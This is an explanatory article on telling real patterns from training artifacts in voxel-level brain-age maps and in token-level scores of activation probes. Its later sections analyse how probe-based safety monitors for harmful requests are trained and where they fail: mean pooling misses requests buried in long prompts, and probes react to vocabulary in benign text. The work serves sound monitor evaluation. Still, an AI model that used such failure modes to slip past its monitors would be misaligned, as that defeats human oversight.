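# Telling real structure from training artifacts in voxel-level and token-level model outputs

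## Fine-grained scores, and what it means for their pattern to be real

A fine-grained output has a separate value for each small part of the model's input, such as each voxel of a brain scan or each token of a text. A voxel is a small cube of the scanned volume, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. Often nobody can supply correct values for the parts, so developers train the model on a global label, a single label for the whole scan or text. Machine-learning researchers call a common version of this problem multiple instance learning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines it as using labelled "bags" of unlabelled instances to train a classifier for single instances.

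The local values form a pattern that sometimes contains information about the input. The pattern can also be a training artifact, meaning that it comes from the model's training and not from any local property of the input.

### A coloured scan and a coloured text

A local brain-age map colours an MRI scan by the age a model predicts for each part of the brain. In a healthy 64-year-old, one region might come out at 70 and another at 60. *Local Brain-Age* (Popescu, Glocker and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to produce such maps for individuals, whereas most earlier models predicted one age per scan. Clinical researchers now interpret regional estimates as well. *The Influence of Contralesional Brain Age Gradients on Chronic Stroke Aphasia Severity* relates them to language loss after a stroke.

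However, nobody knows the true age of a single brain region, so *A voxel-level approach to brain age prediction* (Gianchandani, Dibaji and colleagues, 2023) starts from the person's chronological age as the target for every voxel. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets. Here the main part of the loss is the average number of years by which the voxel predictions are off. If the target is 64 everywhere, a flat map of 64s has a loss of zero. The labels contain none of the regional variation that makes the map interesting.

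Now picture a conversation with a chatbot in which each token has a colour for how harmful it looks. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. These are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from them, and the simplest kind takes a weighted sum. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe computes

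*s*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *a*<sub>t</sub> + *b*

and squeezes *s*<sub>t</sub> into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a network's internal states contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers turned them into safety monitors. A monitor is a system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations in order to flag unwanted behaviour.

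Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, show such a score over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. It starts near zero, then climbs and crosses the alert threshold partway through. They trained their own probe on labels for separate chunks of a conversation, but four of the seven probes in their comparison were trained on one label per turn or per trace (the full record of an interaction).

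A pooling rule is the formula that turns many token scores into one score for the sequence, which can then be compared with a global label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers six such rules, including the mean, the maximum and the last token's score. If the loss depends only on the pooled score, the loss is the same for all patterns of token scores that pool to the same number. For example, in a text of four tokens, the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and the scores 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 both have a mean of 0.3. If the rule is the maximum and the highest score is 0.9, the pooled score is 0.9 whichever token has it.

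A model can therefore classify a whole input correctly while scoring its parts wrongly. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out that a classifier can label a bag correctly after recognising one easy positive instance, and training then gives it no push to find the hard ones. In medical imaging, *Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that are excellent at classifying whole bags but comparatively weak at locating the positive instances. Alfano and colleagues saw a similar split in text, where training on one label per trace worked better for detecting harmful traces and training on chunk labels worked better for locating the harm inside them.

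### Four claims that a pattern may support

"The pattern is real" can mean at least four things.

- (a) The pattern would recur if somebody trained the system again, for example from a different random starting point.
- (b) The pattern depends on what the network learned, and not only on its architecture and the input.
- (c) The pattern lines up with another map or annotation more than chance allows.
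- (d) The pattern marks the place in the input that causes the property: the tissue that has aged, or the words that make the request harmful.

Confusing these is a known source of error in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a standard analysis found "emotional" voxels in a scan of a dead fish, distinguishes several ways an explanation can fail. One is variance, such as a result that changes with the random seed. Another is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim, as when they find that a probe can read a concept from the activations and conclude that the network computes with it. More training runs help with variance but not with a mismatch.

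A pattern can fail as early as (a). Two runs with the same accuracy on whole texts may give high scores to different tokens, because different token scores can pool to the same text score.

A pattern can recur across training runs without satisfying (b). Many image networks surround the scan with zeros so that their filters can be applied at the border, and this padding can leave a rim of odd values around the edge of the output. The rim appears after every training run, which satisfies (a). But the padding can also produce a rim in a copy of the network with random weights, so claim (b) fails.

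A pattern can satisfy (b) and fail (c) if, for example, the harmful texts in the training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones. A probe with a running memory can then lower its loss by raising its score slightly at every token. The probe learned this rise, and random weights would reproduce it only by luck. But if experts underline the harmful sentences in some new texts, and those sentences can appear anywhere, the rising score will match the underlining no better than any other slowly drifting curve would.

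The gap between (c) and (d) is the most likely to cause trouble for a monitor. Suppose experts underline the sentences about building a bomb, and the probe's highest scores fall in those same sentences, on words like "detonate". The scores match the underlining far better than chance, but the probe may be responding to vocabulary, in which case the same words in a chat about a video game would also set it off. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that most of the probes it compared made this kind of mistake, classifying some benign talk about in-game strategy as harmful. Their scores followed the topic, which often, but not always, appears where the harm is.

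If deleting the word "detonate" lowered the score, that would show the word had raised it, but it would not settle (d) either. To learn what makes the text harmful, someone has to judge the edited text independently of the monitor.

A later claim in the list of four can sometimes hold without an earlier one. For example, an untrained image network may respond strongly wherever light tissue meets dark, and an anatomical atlas has boundaries in many of the same places. The network's map could then satisfy (c) without satisfying (b), so a good match with anatomy does not prove that the network learned any anatomy.

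### Null hypotheses and p-values

To test claim (c), we first need to define "more than chance allows". A null hypothesis is the statement that the effect is absent, for instance that a monitor's scores have no relation to where the experts underlined. A test statistic is a number, computed from the data, that tends to be large when the effect is present, such as the correlation between scores and underlining, or the average score inside the underlined passages minus the average outside. A null model is a procedure that generates data or networks that lack the effect but keep other chosen properties.

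The test itself is simple. Compute the statistic on the real data, generate *B* artificial cases from the null model, and compute the same statistic on each. The Monte Carlo p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.31 and *B* is 199. If five of the 199 null correlations are 0.31 or higher, *p* = (1 + 5)/200 = 0.03. If none are, *p* = 1/200 = 0.005. A lower *p* would require more null correlations.

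Adding the ones amounts to including the observed arrangement among the random arrangements, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes. If the null hypothesis is true and the null model is right, the observed value is one more draw from the same source. It is then equally likely to take any rank among the 200 values, so the chance that it lands in the top six is 6/200.

Leaving out the ones and dividing the plain count by *B* makes the test too lenient. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive a formula for the resulting false positive rate, which is the share of cases without a real effect in which a test reports one. With 20 null cases and a cut-off of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. The problem grows with the number of tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with no real effects, each tested with 1,000 random rearrangements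 of the data, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. Running a separate test at every voxel creates the same problem.

A p-value of 0.03 means that results at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time if the null hypothesis were true, not that the pattern has a 3 percent chance of being an artifact. A rejection applies only to the null hypothesis that was tested. In *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard tests for comparing brain maps because they have different null hypotheses and do not reveal which feature of the maps produced a rejection.

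The same formula can work for claim (b), with randomised networks in place of artificial maps, but it is not enough for claim (d). *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* explains that a comparison with a null model can show that a feature goes beyond what is already known, but cannot show that the feature is a cause without further information.

### What a null model has to keep

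The test's validity depends on its null model. Real data have many properties that affect the test statistic but aren't being tested, such as the range of the values, the length of the text or the shape of the brain. Statisticians call these nuisance properties. The null model has to keep all of them and break only the relation being tested. If it also breaks a nuisance property, a small p-value could be due to either change.

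*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses the word "strawman" for a null model that leaves out known features of the data. Tests against a strawman nearly always succeed, because the real data differ from it in those known features. The remedy is to use artificial data that match every known feature and are otherwise as random as possible. But if a null model preserves too much, it produces near-copies of the original data, including their alignment, and even a genuine relation will not stand out.

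The most important nuisance property for maps and token scores is autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby locations or tokens to have similar values. In brain maps, some of it is biological, since adjacent tissue is alike, and some comes from processing. *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* names image processing and smoothing as technical sources. Token scores acquire it in a similar way. If a monitor reports the average of the last ten raw scores, neighbouring reports share nine of their ten raw scores and will correlate at about 0.9 even if the raw scores are pure noise.

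Shuffling the values, voxel by voxel or token by token, creates chance data that keeps the range of values and loses any alignment with the other map, but it also destroys the autocorrelation. Ordinary significance tests assume independent values. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) explains that brain maps violate this assumption, which leads to spurious correlations and more false positives. Smooth maps have few independent values, so two of them can easily resemble each other by chance. In simulations reported in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, correlations between unrelated maps averaged zero but varied more as the maps became smoother.

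An extreme case shows how far off the shuffled null can be. Take two unrelated maps of 10,000 voxels, both divided into the same 25 equal patches, with a single value throughout each patch. Suppose their correlation is 0.05. Shuffling single voxels produces null correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√9,999, about 0.01, so 0.05 lies five standard deviations out. Almost certainly none of 999 shuffles will reach it, which gives *p* = 0.001. But each map contains only 25 independent values. Shuffling whole patches gives a standard deviation of 1/√24, about 0.2, and roughly 40 percent of the null correlations are at least 0.05.

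## How training can create a regional pattern: predicting brain age at every voxel

Gianchandani and colleagues anticipated that their network might predict the same age at every voxel, so they added random noise to the voxel labels during training. They explain why they added the noise and report errors with and without it, so their model is a good first example of a training choice that might shape a map.

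### Three outputs and noisy labels

Their network is a U-Net, which can produce output as detailed as its input. An encoder shrinks the scan in stages to a coarse summary, a decoder expands the summary back to full size, and shortcuts between the two restore fine detail. The network has three outputs: an age for every voxel, a single age for the whole brain, and a segmentation that classifies each voxel as grey matter, white matter or cerebrospinal fluid (the liquid in and around the brain). Training reduces a weighted sum of the losses for these three outputs.

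The training scans came from Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study of healthy volunteers aged 18 to 88, with a mean age of 54.24. Gianchandani and colleagues trained on 489 people, used 64 for validation and held back 98. The network received a randomly placed cube from each scan, 128 voxels on a side. Each voxel's label was the person's age plus a random number drawn uniformly between -2 and +2, so two neighbouring voxels in a 64-year-old might be labelled 62.7 and 65.1.

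They hypothesised that the noise, combined with real differences in brain structure, would lead the network to learn how ageing varies across the brain. A companion paper by Gianchandani, Dibaji and colleagues (2023), *Reframing the Brain Age Prediction Problem to a More Interpretable and Quantitative Approach*, places the noise just before the loss calculation. This suggests that they drew new noise at every training step, although they do not state this in either paper. They have published their code, so readers can check. If the noise stayed fixed for each scan, a large network could in principle memorise it, but that would not help with a new person's scan.

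To test the effect of the noise, they trained a second version without it. On 50 Cam-CAN test subjects, the average voxel error was 5.30 years with noise and 6.14 without. On CC359, a dataset of 359 healthy people scanned on machines from three manufacturers, the error was 6.92 years with noise and 8.32 without. Both differences were statistically significant.

However, they compared the errors of the two versions and not their maps, so we don't know whether the maps would have been flat without the noise. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the noise. The noise affects only the voxel labels, yet with it the error of the whole-brain age fell from 8.70 to 5.51 years on CC359 and rose slightly, from 5.83 to 6.11, on Cam-CAN. The noise could have had this effect through the layers that the outputs share, but the difference could also be chance variation between training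 runs. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare test subjects and not repeated runs.

### What the noise does to the loss

The brain-age papers do not work out how the noise changes the loss, but the calculation is short. Suppose the network's prediction at some voxel differs from the person's age by *d* years, where *d* is between 0 and 2. The noisy label lies above the prediction in a share (2 - *d*)/4 of draws, at an average distance of (2 - *d*)/2. It lies below in a share (2 + *d*)/4 of draws, at an average distance of (2 + *d*)/2. Multiplying and adding gives

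expected absolute error = 1 + *d*²/4

The same formula holds for negative *d*, down to -2. Beyond two years in either direction, the expected error is the size of *d*, as it would be without noise.

The constant 1 is the same for every prediction, so it has no effect on training. Training depends on how much the loss increases as a prediction moves away from the label. A difference of half a year adds 0.06 instead of 0.5, one year adds 0.25 instead of 1, and two years adds 1 instead of 2. This is a version of the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

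The noise is independent of the image, so it contains no regional information, and the expected loss is still lowest at *d* = 0. A flat map at the person's age therefore remains the best possible answer. But with the noise, small variations raise the expected loss less, so if something else in the network or the data produces regional differences of a year or so, training will do less to remove them.

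But the noise matters only where a prediction is within two years of the label. If the network overestimates someone's age by five years throughout the brain, the push back towards the label is the same with and without noise. Predictions are probably that close more often on the training scans than the test errors suggest, because networks usually fit their training data better than new data.

There is also evidence that maps can vary without added noise. Popescu and colleagues filled each training block with the person's chronological age, described no added noise, and obtained maps with clear regional differences. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReBA-Pred-Net*, argue by contrast that a shared label makes a model collapse to an over-averaged answer. When they trained their regional model directly on chronological age, its scores on both of their quality measures fell sharply. But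 those measures don't assess how flat a map is, because one compares the distributions of predictions in two groups of healthy people and the other compares patients with healthy people in selected regions.

### The healthy averages and the two-year band

Gianchandani and colleagues averaged their maps within nine anatomical regions for people aged 70 or younger: 40 healthy people, 17 with Alzheimer's disease and 15 with dementia of various or unknown types. The table gives the age gap (predicted age minus chronological age) in years. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between people. The last column gives the healthy group's typical standard deviation between voxels inside the region.

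| Region | Healthy | Alzheimer's | Dementia | Spread within region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate | -1.66 ± 7.85 | 4.28 ± 4.49 | -0.58 ± 11.23 | 1.27 |
| Cerebellum | 0.38 ± 9.65 | 2.10 ± 5.54 | 5.44 ± 10.80 | 3.61 |
| Frontal lobe | -1.15 ± 7.04 | 2.40 ± 3.92 | -1.14 ± 9.55 | 2.78 |
| Insula | -1.56 ± 8.05 | 3.29 ± 3.97 | -0.21 ± 11.14 | 1.70 |
| Occipital lobe | 1.46 ± 8.03 | 1.49 ± 6.13 | 4.37 ± 11.83 | 2.89 |
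| Parietal lobe | 0.54 ± 7.56 | 2.16 ± 5.15 | 3.31 ± 10.69 | 2.61 |
| Putamen | -1.90 ± 8.17 | 3.26 ± 3.91 | -0.31 ± 11.20 | 1.22 |
| Temporal lobe | -1.09 ± 7.52 | 2.82 ± 3.12 | 1.96 ± 9.90 | 3.87 |
| Thalamus | -1.28 ± 8.46 | 2.99 ± 3.69 | 1.41 ± 11.10 | 1.05 |

All nine healthy averages lie between -2 and +2, the range in which the noise keeps the penalty for departures small. This is a reason to doubt the healthy pattern, because if it came from some weak quirk of the network, the quirk could most easily persist through training in that range.

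The averages could be small for other reasons, so this does not prove an artifact. Real regional differences in healthy ageing may be modest when averaged over people. The table also uses maps after bias correction, which subtracts the average gap found in other healthy people. A perfect correction would bring every healthy average close to zero, whatever the network had learned.

These averages could also be due to chance. With a standard deviation of about 8 years between people, the average of 40 people has a standard error of about 1.3 years, so none of the averages is clearly different from zero. The differences between regions may be more certain, because someone whose brain looks old in one region tends to look old in the others. Training several networks with noise and several without, then comparing their maps, would be a more direct check than looking at the size of the averages.

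### Regions that reveal age unequally

A regional pattern can also arise when all regions age at the same rate but age is easier to predict from some than from others. The simplified example below illustrates this and is not a result from the brain-age papers.

Suppose a linear model predicts age from the tissue in one region. Its R² is the share of the variation in age that the prediction accounts for. If the region reveals nothing about age, R² is 0, and the safest prediction for everybody is the mean age of the training set. If it reveals age perfectly, R² is 1. In between, the best linear predictor shrinks its predictions towards the mean. For people of age *a* and a training mean *m*, the average prediction is

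*m* + R² × (*a* - *m*)

With the Cam-CAN mean age of 54.24, the average prediction for healthy 70-year-olds is 54.24 + 0.9 × 15.76, or about 68.4, in a region with an R² of 0.9. In a region with an R² of 0.5, it is about 62.1. On a map, the second region looks more than six years younger than the first, although both have aged by the same amount. At age 30, the predictions are about 32.4 and 42.1, so the less informative region looks older.

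Real brain-age networks are not linear, and training on absolute error steers their predictions towards the median age instead of the mean. The exact numbers will differ, but predictions are still pulled towards the middle of the training set's ages. This effect is familiar to brain-age researchers. Popescu and colleagues attribute it to noise in the imaging features and note that it grows as a model's accuracy falls.

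They also found that accuracy differs between regions. In their test data, errors were lower in the prefrontal cortex and deep brain structures, and higher in the occipital lobe, cerebellum and brainstem. The correlation between predicted and actual age followed a similar pattern. They therefore measured unequal information across regions, but nobody has yet shown that label noise changes a map.

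### What bias correction removes

Age bias correction is the usual remedy. In the simplest version, researchers take healthy people who were not in the training set, fit a straight line that predicts the age gap from chronological age, and subtract the predicted gap from each new person's gap. Popescu and colleagues found that this method failed at the voxel level. Instead, they grouped 200 healthy people into age bins, mostly five years wide, and computed the average gap for every voxel in each bin. They then subtracted the averages for a person's age bin from that person's map, voxel by voxel. Gianchandani and colleagues did the same with 144 healthy people from three datasets.

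Anderson, Jomsky and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network Reveals the Cortical Morphology of Local Brain Aging*, instead applied one correction across the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer. They fitted a line at each point, then averaged all the slopes and intercepts to get that correction. They did this to retain local variation that might be biological, but it also leaves differences in shrinkage in place.

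In the earlier example, the two regions' gaps for a 70-year-old are -1.6 and -7.9 years before correction. The average correction adds about 4.7 years to both, which leaves one region looking about three years too old and the other about three years too young. This removes the bias for the brain as a whole but leaves a regional pattern unrelated to ageing. The Alzheimer's patients and healthy people in the test data had similar average ages, so comparing the two groups can cancel this pattern, but it would still appear in one person's map.

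A separate correction for every voxel avoids this but adds sampling error. Popescu and colleagues' method spreads 200 people over about 14 age bins, or about 14 people per bin. They report that the brain-wide gaps of healthy people have a standard deviation of about 7.5 years, so the average of 14 people has a standard error of about 2 years. Much of this error shifts the whole map up or down. Any part that differs between regions adds the same pattern to the map of every person in that age bin.

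Subtracting an average also doesn't equalise how strongly the predictions in different regions respond to changes in the tissue. In the simple linear model, if a region's tissue looks 10 years older than normal, the prediction rises by R² × 10 years. A disease that aged the entire brain by 10 years would therefore add 9 years to the map in the region where R² is 0.9 and 5 years in the region where it is 0.5. Bias correction would leave that difference in place, and the disease would appear to affect some regions more than others.

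The correction also assumes that patients have the same bias as healthy people of their age. Gianchandani and colleagues doubt this, because a diseased brain that looks older than its age should have the bias of an older brain. They excluded people over 70 from the regional analysis partly for this reason, and warn that the remaining bias may make the patients' gaps look too low.

### Overlapping views and built-in anatomy

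The age predicted at a voxel also depends on the surrounding voxels. The part of the input that can affect an output is called its receptive field. Popescu and colleagues calculated that if their network learns no relation at the level of single voxels, its true resolution is a block of 23 × 23 × 23 voxels. Their voxels are 1.5 mm wide, so the block is about 3.5 cm across, which is wider than the amygdala. They also point out that giving every voxel the same label biases the network towards using the surroundings, since nothing about the label is specific to one voxel.

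Two neighbouring voxels with fields of that size share about 96 percent of their input, so their predicted ages will usually be similar even if the tissue changes abruptly between them. Gianchandani and colleagues were concerned that noisy labels might produce a speckled map, with old and young voxels side by side. Their maps were smooth, with clusters of similar voxels, and they took this as a sign that the noise does no harm, since ageing also affects whole regions. Smoothness does count against speckle, but a network cannot predict random noise on a new scan, and overlapping receptive fields would produce clusters with or without regional ageing.

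The spreads within regions fit this explanation. They are smallest in small structures such as the thalamus and putamen and largest in the big lobes and the cerebellum, as they would be for any smooth map. They also hardly change with disease. In the thalamus, the spread is 1.05 years in the healthy group, 1.06 in Alzheimer's disease and 1.01 in dementia.

The size of the receptive field is a design choice that also partly determines how much a map varies between regions. If each receptive field covered the entire brain, the model could use all the available information to predict the same age at every voxel, and the map would be nearly flat. With smaller fields, each prediction uses less information, and predictions can differ more between voxels.

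Cropping can also create a regional pattern. If a scan is 192 voxels wide and each 128-voxel crop is placed at random inside it, the middle third of the scan appears in every crop, but a voxel 20 places from the edge appears in only about a third of them. The network therefore trains less often on outer tissue, and it always sees that tissue near the border of the crop, where half of a voxel's surroundings may be missing. Either effect could make predictions there less accurate and so shrink them more.

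Some tools divide the scan into fixed, overlapping blocks. *volBrain*, an online service for analysing brain scans, predicts an age for each voxel in every block that contains it and averages the results, according to *Association between cardiovascular disease risk, regional brain age gap, and cognition*. Voxels near the edge of the volume lie in fewer blocks, so their ages are averaged over fewer predictions and may be noisier.

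A network's reach also matters in applied work. *The Influence of Contralesional Brain Age Gradients on Chronic Stroke Aphasia Severity* used volBrain on people with left-hemisphere damage. The researchers filled each lesion with mirrored tissue from the right hemisphere so that the software could run. They interpreted only the right side, which is sound only if the filled-in tissue has little influence on the ages predicted there. They argue that the tool does not need to mix much information between hemispheres.

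The segmentation task is another possible source of structure. Gianchandani and colleagues included it to make the network learn features of brain anatomy. The segmentations overlapped well with the reference ones, scoring 0.89 on Cam-CAN and 0.83 on CC359, where 1 is perfect. The researchers conclude that structural features, not background noise, drive the age predictions. The scores show that the network contains such features, but not that the age output uses them, or uses them correctly. A network that has learned tissue borders for segmentation may also change its predicted age at those borders, which would make the age map look anatomical partly because the training included anatomy.

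A later experiment gives the authors some support on this point. In *Investigating Voxel-level Brain Age Prediction as a Pretext Task*, Nasser, Souza and El-Sheimy dropped the segmentation and whole-brain tasks but otherwise kept the earlier method. With 1,710 scans, three architectures reached voxel errors between 5.9 and 7.2 years. They then retrained the best one to segment brain structures, and with only 26 or 52 labelled scans it did better than a network trained from scratch. A network evidently learns useful anatomy from predicting age even without a segmentation task, but the experiment does not show whether its regional ages are right.

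Other recent models build in relations between regions more explicitly. Shao and colleagues added a loss that pulls the predicted ages of regions in the same functional network (a set of regions that work together) towards their average. They justify the loss by citing clinical knowledge that such regions age alike, and their results were worse without it. But their maps can't serve as evidence that regions in one network age alike, because training imposed the similarity. In *SurfAge-Net*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predict the age of a patch of cortex partly from neighbouring patches and the opposite hemisphere, so an unusual value in one patch may originate in another. They avoid single-voxel predictions, which they consider too sensitive to noise, misalignment and smoothing.

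Smoothing a model's output can also hide the effects of training. Anderson and colleagues averaged each point with its neighbours four times to remove "visually apparent model artifacts". This should reduce fine-grained errors, but a broad artifact would remain almost unchanged and look more like biology afterwards.

### Evidence from accuracy, disease and anatomy

Gianchandani and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for their maps, including accuracy. Their errors are well below those of Popescu and colleagues' method, which had a voxel error of 8.84 years on the same Cam-CAN test and 16.74 on CC359. The low errors are good evidence that the network extracts age from brain scans, but they cannot show that the regional differences are right, because every departure from the person's chronological age counts as error. Suppose half of a healthy 64-year-old's brain resembled that of a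 60-year-old and the other half that of a 68-year-old. A map that showed this correctly would have an error of four years, while a map that assigned 64 to every voxel would have an error of zero.

In the Alzheimer's disease group, the average gap was higher than in the healthy group in all nine regions, and significantly so in six. So the output responds to the state of the brain, as it should. It is less clear whether it locates the disease, because a brain-wide change combined with unequal sensitivity would also raise the gap more in some regions than in others. The mixed dementia group did not differ significantly from the healthy group in any region.

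Scanner differences also complicate these comparisons, because the healthy scans came from the same study as the training data and the patients' scans came from two other collections. Popescu and colleagues scanned 11 people on two machines and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements match perfectly. The median across voxels was 0.76, with lower values in the brainstem and cerebellum, so a change of scanner can affect some regions more than others. The cerebellum also had the largest gap in Gianchandani and colleagues' dementia group. That is a reason to check whether the scanner contributed, but it doesn't explain the gap, because the two studies used different networks.

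On a single scanner, the median agreement between two scans of the same person was high, at 0.98. But both scans went through the same trained network, so any fixed pattern that training had left in it would have repeated just as consistently.

Popescu and colleagues' comparison of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people shows how easily a map can seem more conclusive than it is. Using one average gap per person, they got a *t* statistic of -3.64. When they averaged the maps within each group and treated the voxels as the sample, they got -1,606, although the number of patients was the same and neighbouring voxels are far from independent. The same approach gave the nucleus accumbens an effect size of about 30, which they suggest may reflect how little the gaps vary within such a small region. Ranking regions by these effect sizes partly ranks them by how small they are.

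Agreement with anatomy is better evidence when it links a region's predicted age to that region's own tissue. Popescu and colleagues correlated each region's age gap with its volume in healthy people, and found that a region tended to look older when it was smaller. The correlation was about -0.48 for the amygdala and -0.44 for the hippocampus, but only about -0.16 for the caudate. Shrinkage towards the mean would tend to produce a positive correlation, because older people have smaller volumes and predictions that are too low for their age. So the maps probably contain information about brain tissue. Showing that this information is local would require a further test, such as whether the volume of the hippocampus predicts the age gap there better than it predicts the gaps in other regions.

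A radiologist on Gianchandani and colleagues' team also reviewed the maps. High predicted ages in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, fitted the enlargement that often accompanies dementia. A high predicted age in the caudate fitted earlier reports that this structure is smaller in Alzheimer's disease. High predicted ages at the back of the brain were more surprising, since shrinkage there is uncommon in dementia. The team suggests that some patients may have had Lewy body dementia or an unusual form of Alzheimer's, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The review gives little protection against an artifact, because both the expected and the unexpected regions received plausible explanations afterwards.

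Naming the regions in advance is a stricter test. Shao and colleagues selected four regions that earlier research links to Parkinson's disease and converted the age gaps there to a score between 0 and 100 percent. Parkinson's patients scored about 60 percent, while healthy people and Alzheimer's patients both scored about 20 percent. The low Alzheimer's scores make the result more convincing, because a model that predicted older ages everywhere in any diseased brain should have given those patients high scores too. Even so, Shao and colleagues call their validation necessary but not sufficient, and few diseases have well-established regions to test.

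## How training shapes the token scores of a monitor

In the brain-age networks, every voxel had its own target. Most text probes instead pool their token scores and compare only the pooled score with the label, so the pooling rule largely determines which tokens training affects.

### From token scores to a loss

A streaming activation probe scores a text while the language model is still processing or writing it. At each token, it computes the weighted sum from the first section, which is the token's logit, *z*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *a*<sub>t</sub> + *b*. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>-*z*</sup>) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50 percent and a logit of 3 means about 95 percent. The language model works from left to right, so the activations at a token depend on that token and everything before it.

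A pooling rule combines the logits into one number *Z*. The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange (a user's message and the assistant's answer) and 0 for a harmless one. The usual loss is -log σ(*Z*) for harmful exchanges and -log(1 - σ(*Z*)) for harmless ones. If one token's logit changes slightly, the loss changes at the rate

(σ(*Z*) - *y*) × (change in *Z* per unit change in *z*<sub>t</sub>)

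The first factor is the same for every token in the text. The second, the token's share of the training signal, depends on the pooling rule. The table gives the shares for a text of four tokens with logits 3, 1, 0 and 0.

| Pooling rule | Pooled logit | Share of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 2.54 | 1.18, -0.06, -0.06, -0.06 |
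| Attention with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of 2 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Mean of the top 2 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

### How each rule distributes the signal

When a text's score is the mean of its token logits, training pushes all the logits in a harmful text up equally, including those of words like "please", and pushes all the logits in a harmless text down. Words equally common in both kinds of text should end up with little effect on the score.

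Mean pooling works badly when the harm takes up a small part of a long text. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets one nine-thousandth of the weight in the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested this with harmful requests placed among whole code repositories, and a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13 percent of them. Linear probes trained with the mean and then scored at test time by the highest value of a moving average missed 1.73 percent. However, false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5 to 13.55 percent.

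That result is evidence that training on whole-text labels gave the token scores some local information, which was then lost in the mean. The ordinary prompts contained similar code, so the higher peaks in the harmful prompts probably came from the harmful requests. But the peaks may not have fallen on the requests themselves, because activations at later tokens can also carry information about an earlier request.

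When a probe is trained on the maximum of its token scores, only the highest-scoring token receives any training signal. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* notes that this biases the probe towards the most high-stakes token. The paper's mean, softmax and attention probes did best overall, and the researchers suggest this is because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

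The softmax-weighted mean gives each token a weight proportional to e<sup>*z*</sup>. In the example the weights are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, and the weighted mean is 2.54. The three lower-scoring tokens have negative shares in the table because raising a low logit also raises that token's weight, which takes weight from the high-scoring token and lowers the average. In a harmful text, training therefore pushes the top token up and the other three slightly down. Some of the contrast between a "harmful" word and its neighbours comes from this arithmetic.

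Attention pooling also takes a weighted mean, but a second learned function of the activations sets the weights. Each token therefore has a logit and a weight, and the token with the largest weight may not have the largest logit. In the table, the third token has 70 percent of the weight but a logit of 0. A heatmap of the weights would highlight that token, while a heatmap of the logits would highlight the first.

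In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, here meaning that an assistant agrees with a user's false claim. The replies follow a template, and the sycophantic and honest versions usually differ only in the final answer, so this is a rare case in which the right location is known. In the one example they show, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the answer token. Equal weights across a 12-token reply would give that token 0.08.

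The maximum rolling mean is larger when high logits are close together. If four consecutive tokens had logits of 3, 0, 1 and 0, the best two-token window would average 1.5, although the two highest logits average 2. A probe trained with rolling means may therefore show harm in compact passages partly because the training rule favours them.

### What the label leaves open

Different token scores can give the same loss, as in the first section's example. Under mean pooling, the logits (4, 0, -1) and (1, 1, 1) both average to 1.

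A linear probe can't choose freely between such patterns, because the same *w* and *b* score every token in every text. To see how much this helps, suppose the activations have only two components: technical vocabulary and a request for instructions. A harmful text has two tokens, with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). A harmless text has two tokens that are both (-1, -1). With *b* = 0, three different probes do equally well:

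- *w* = (2, 0) gives the harmful tokens logits of 4 and 0.
- *w* = (0, 2) gives them 0 and 4.
- *w* = (1, 1) gives them 2 and 2.

All three probes have a pooled logit of 2 on the harmful text and -2 on the harmless one. If we add a harmless text that contains technical vocabulary but no request, with activations (2, 0) and (0, 0), their pooled logits on it are 2, 0 and 1, so the second probe has the lowest loss. The added text therefore determines which token in the harmful text gets the high score, although nobody labelled any tokens.

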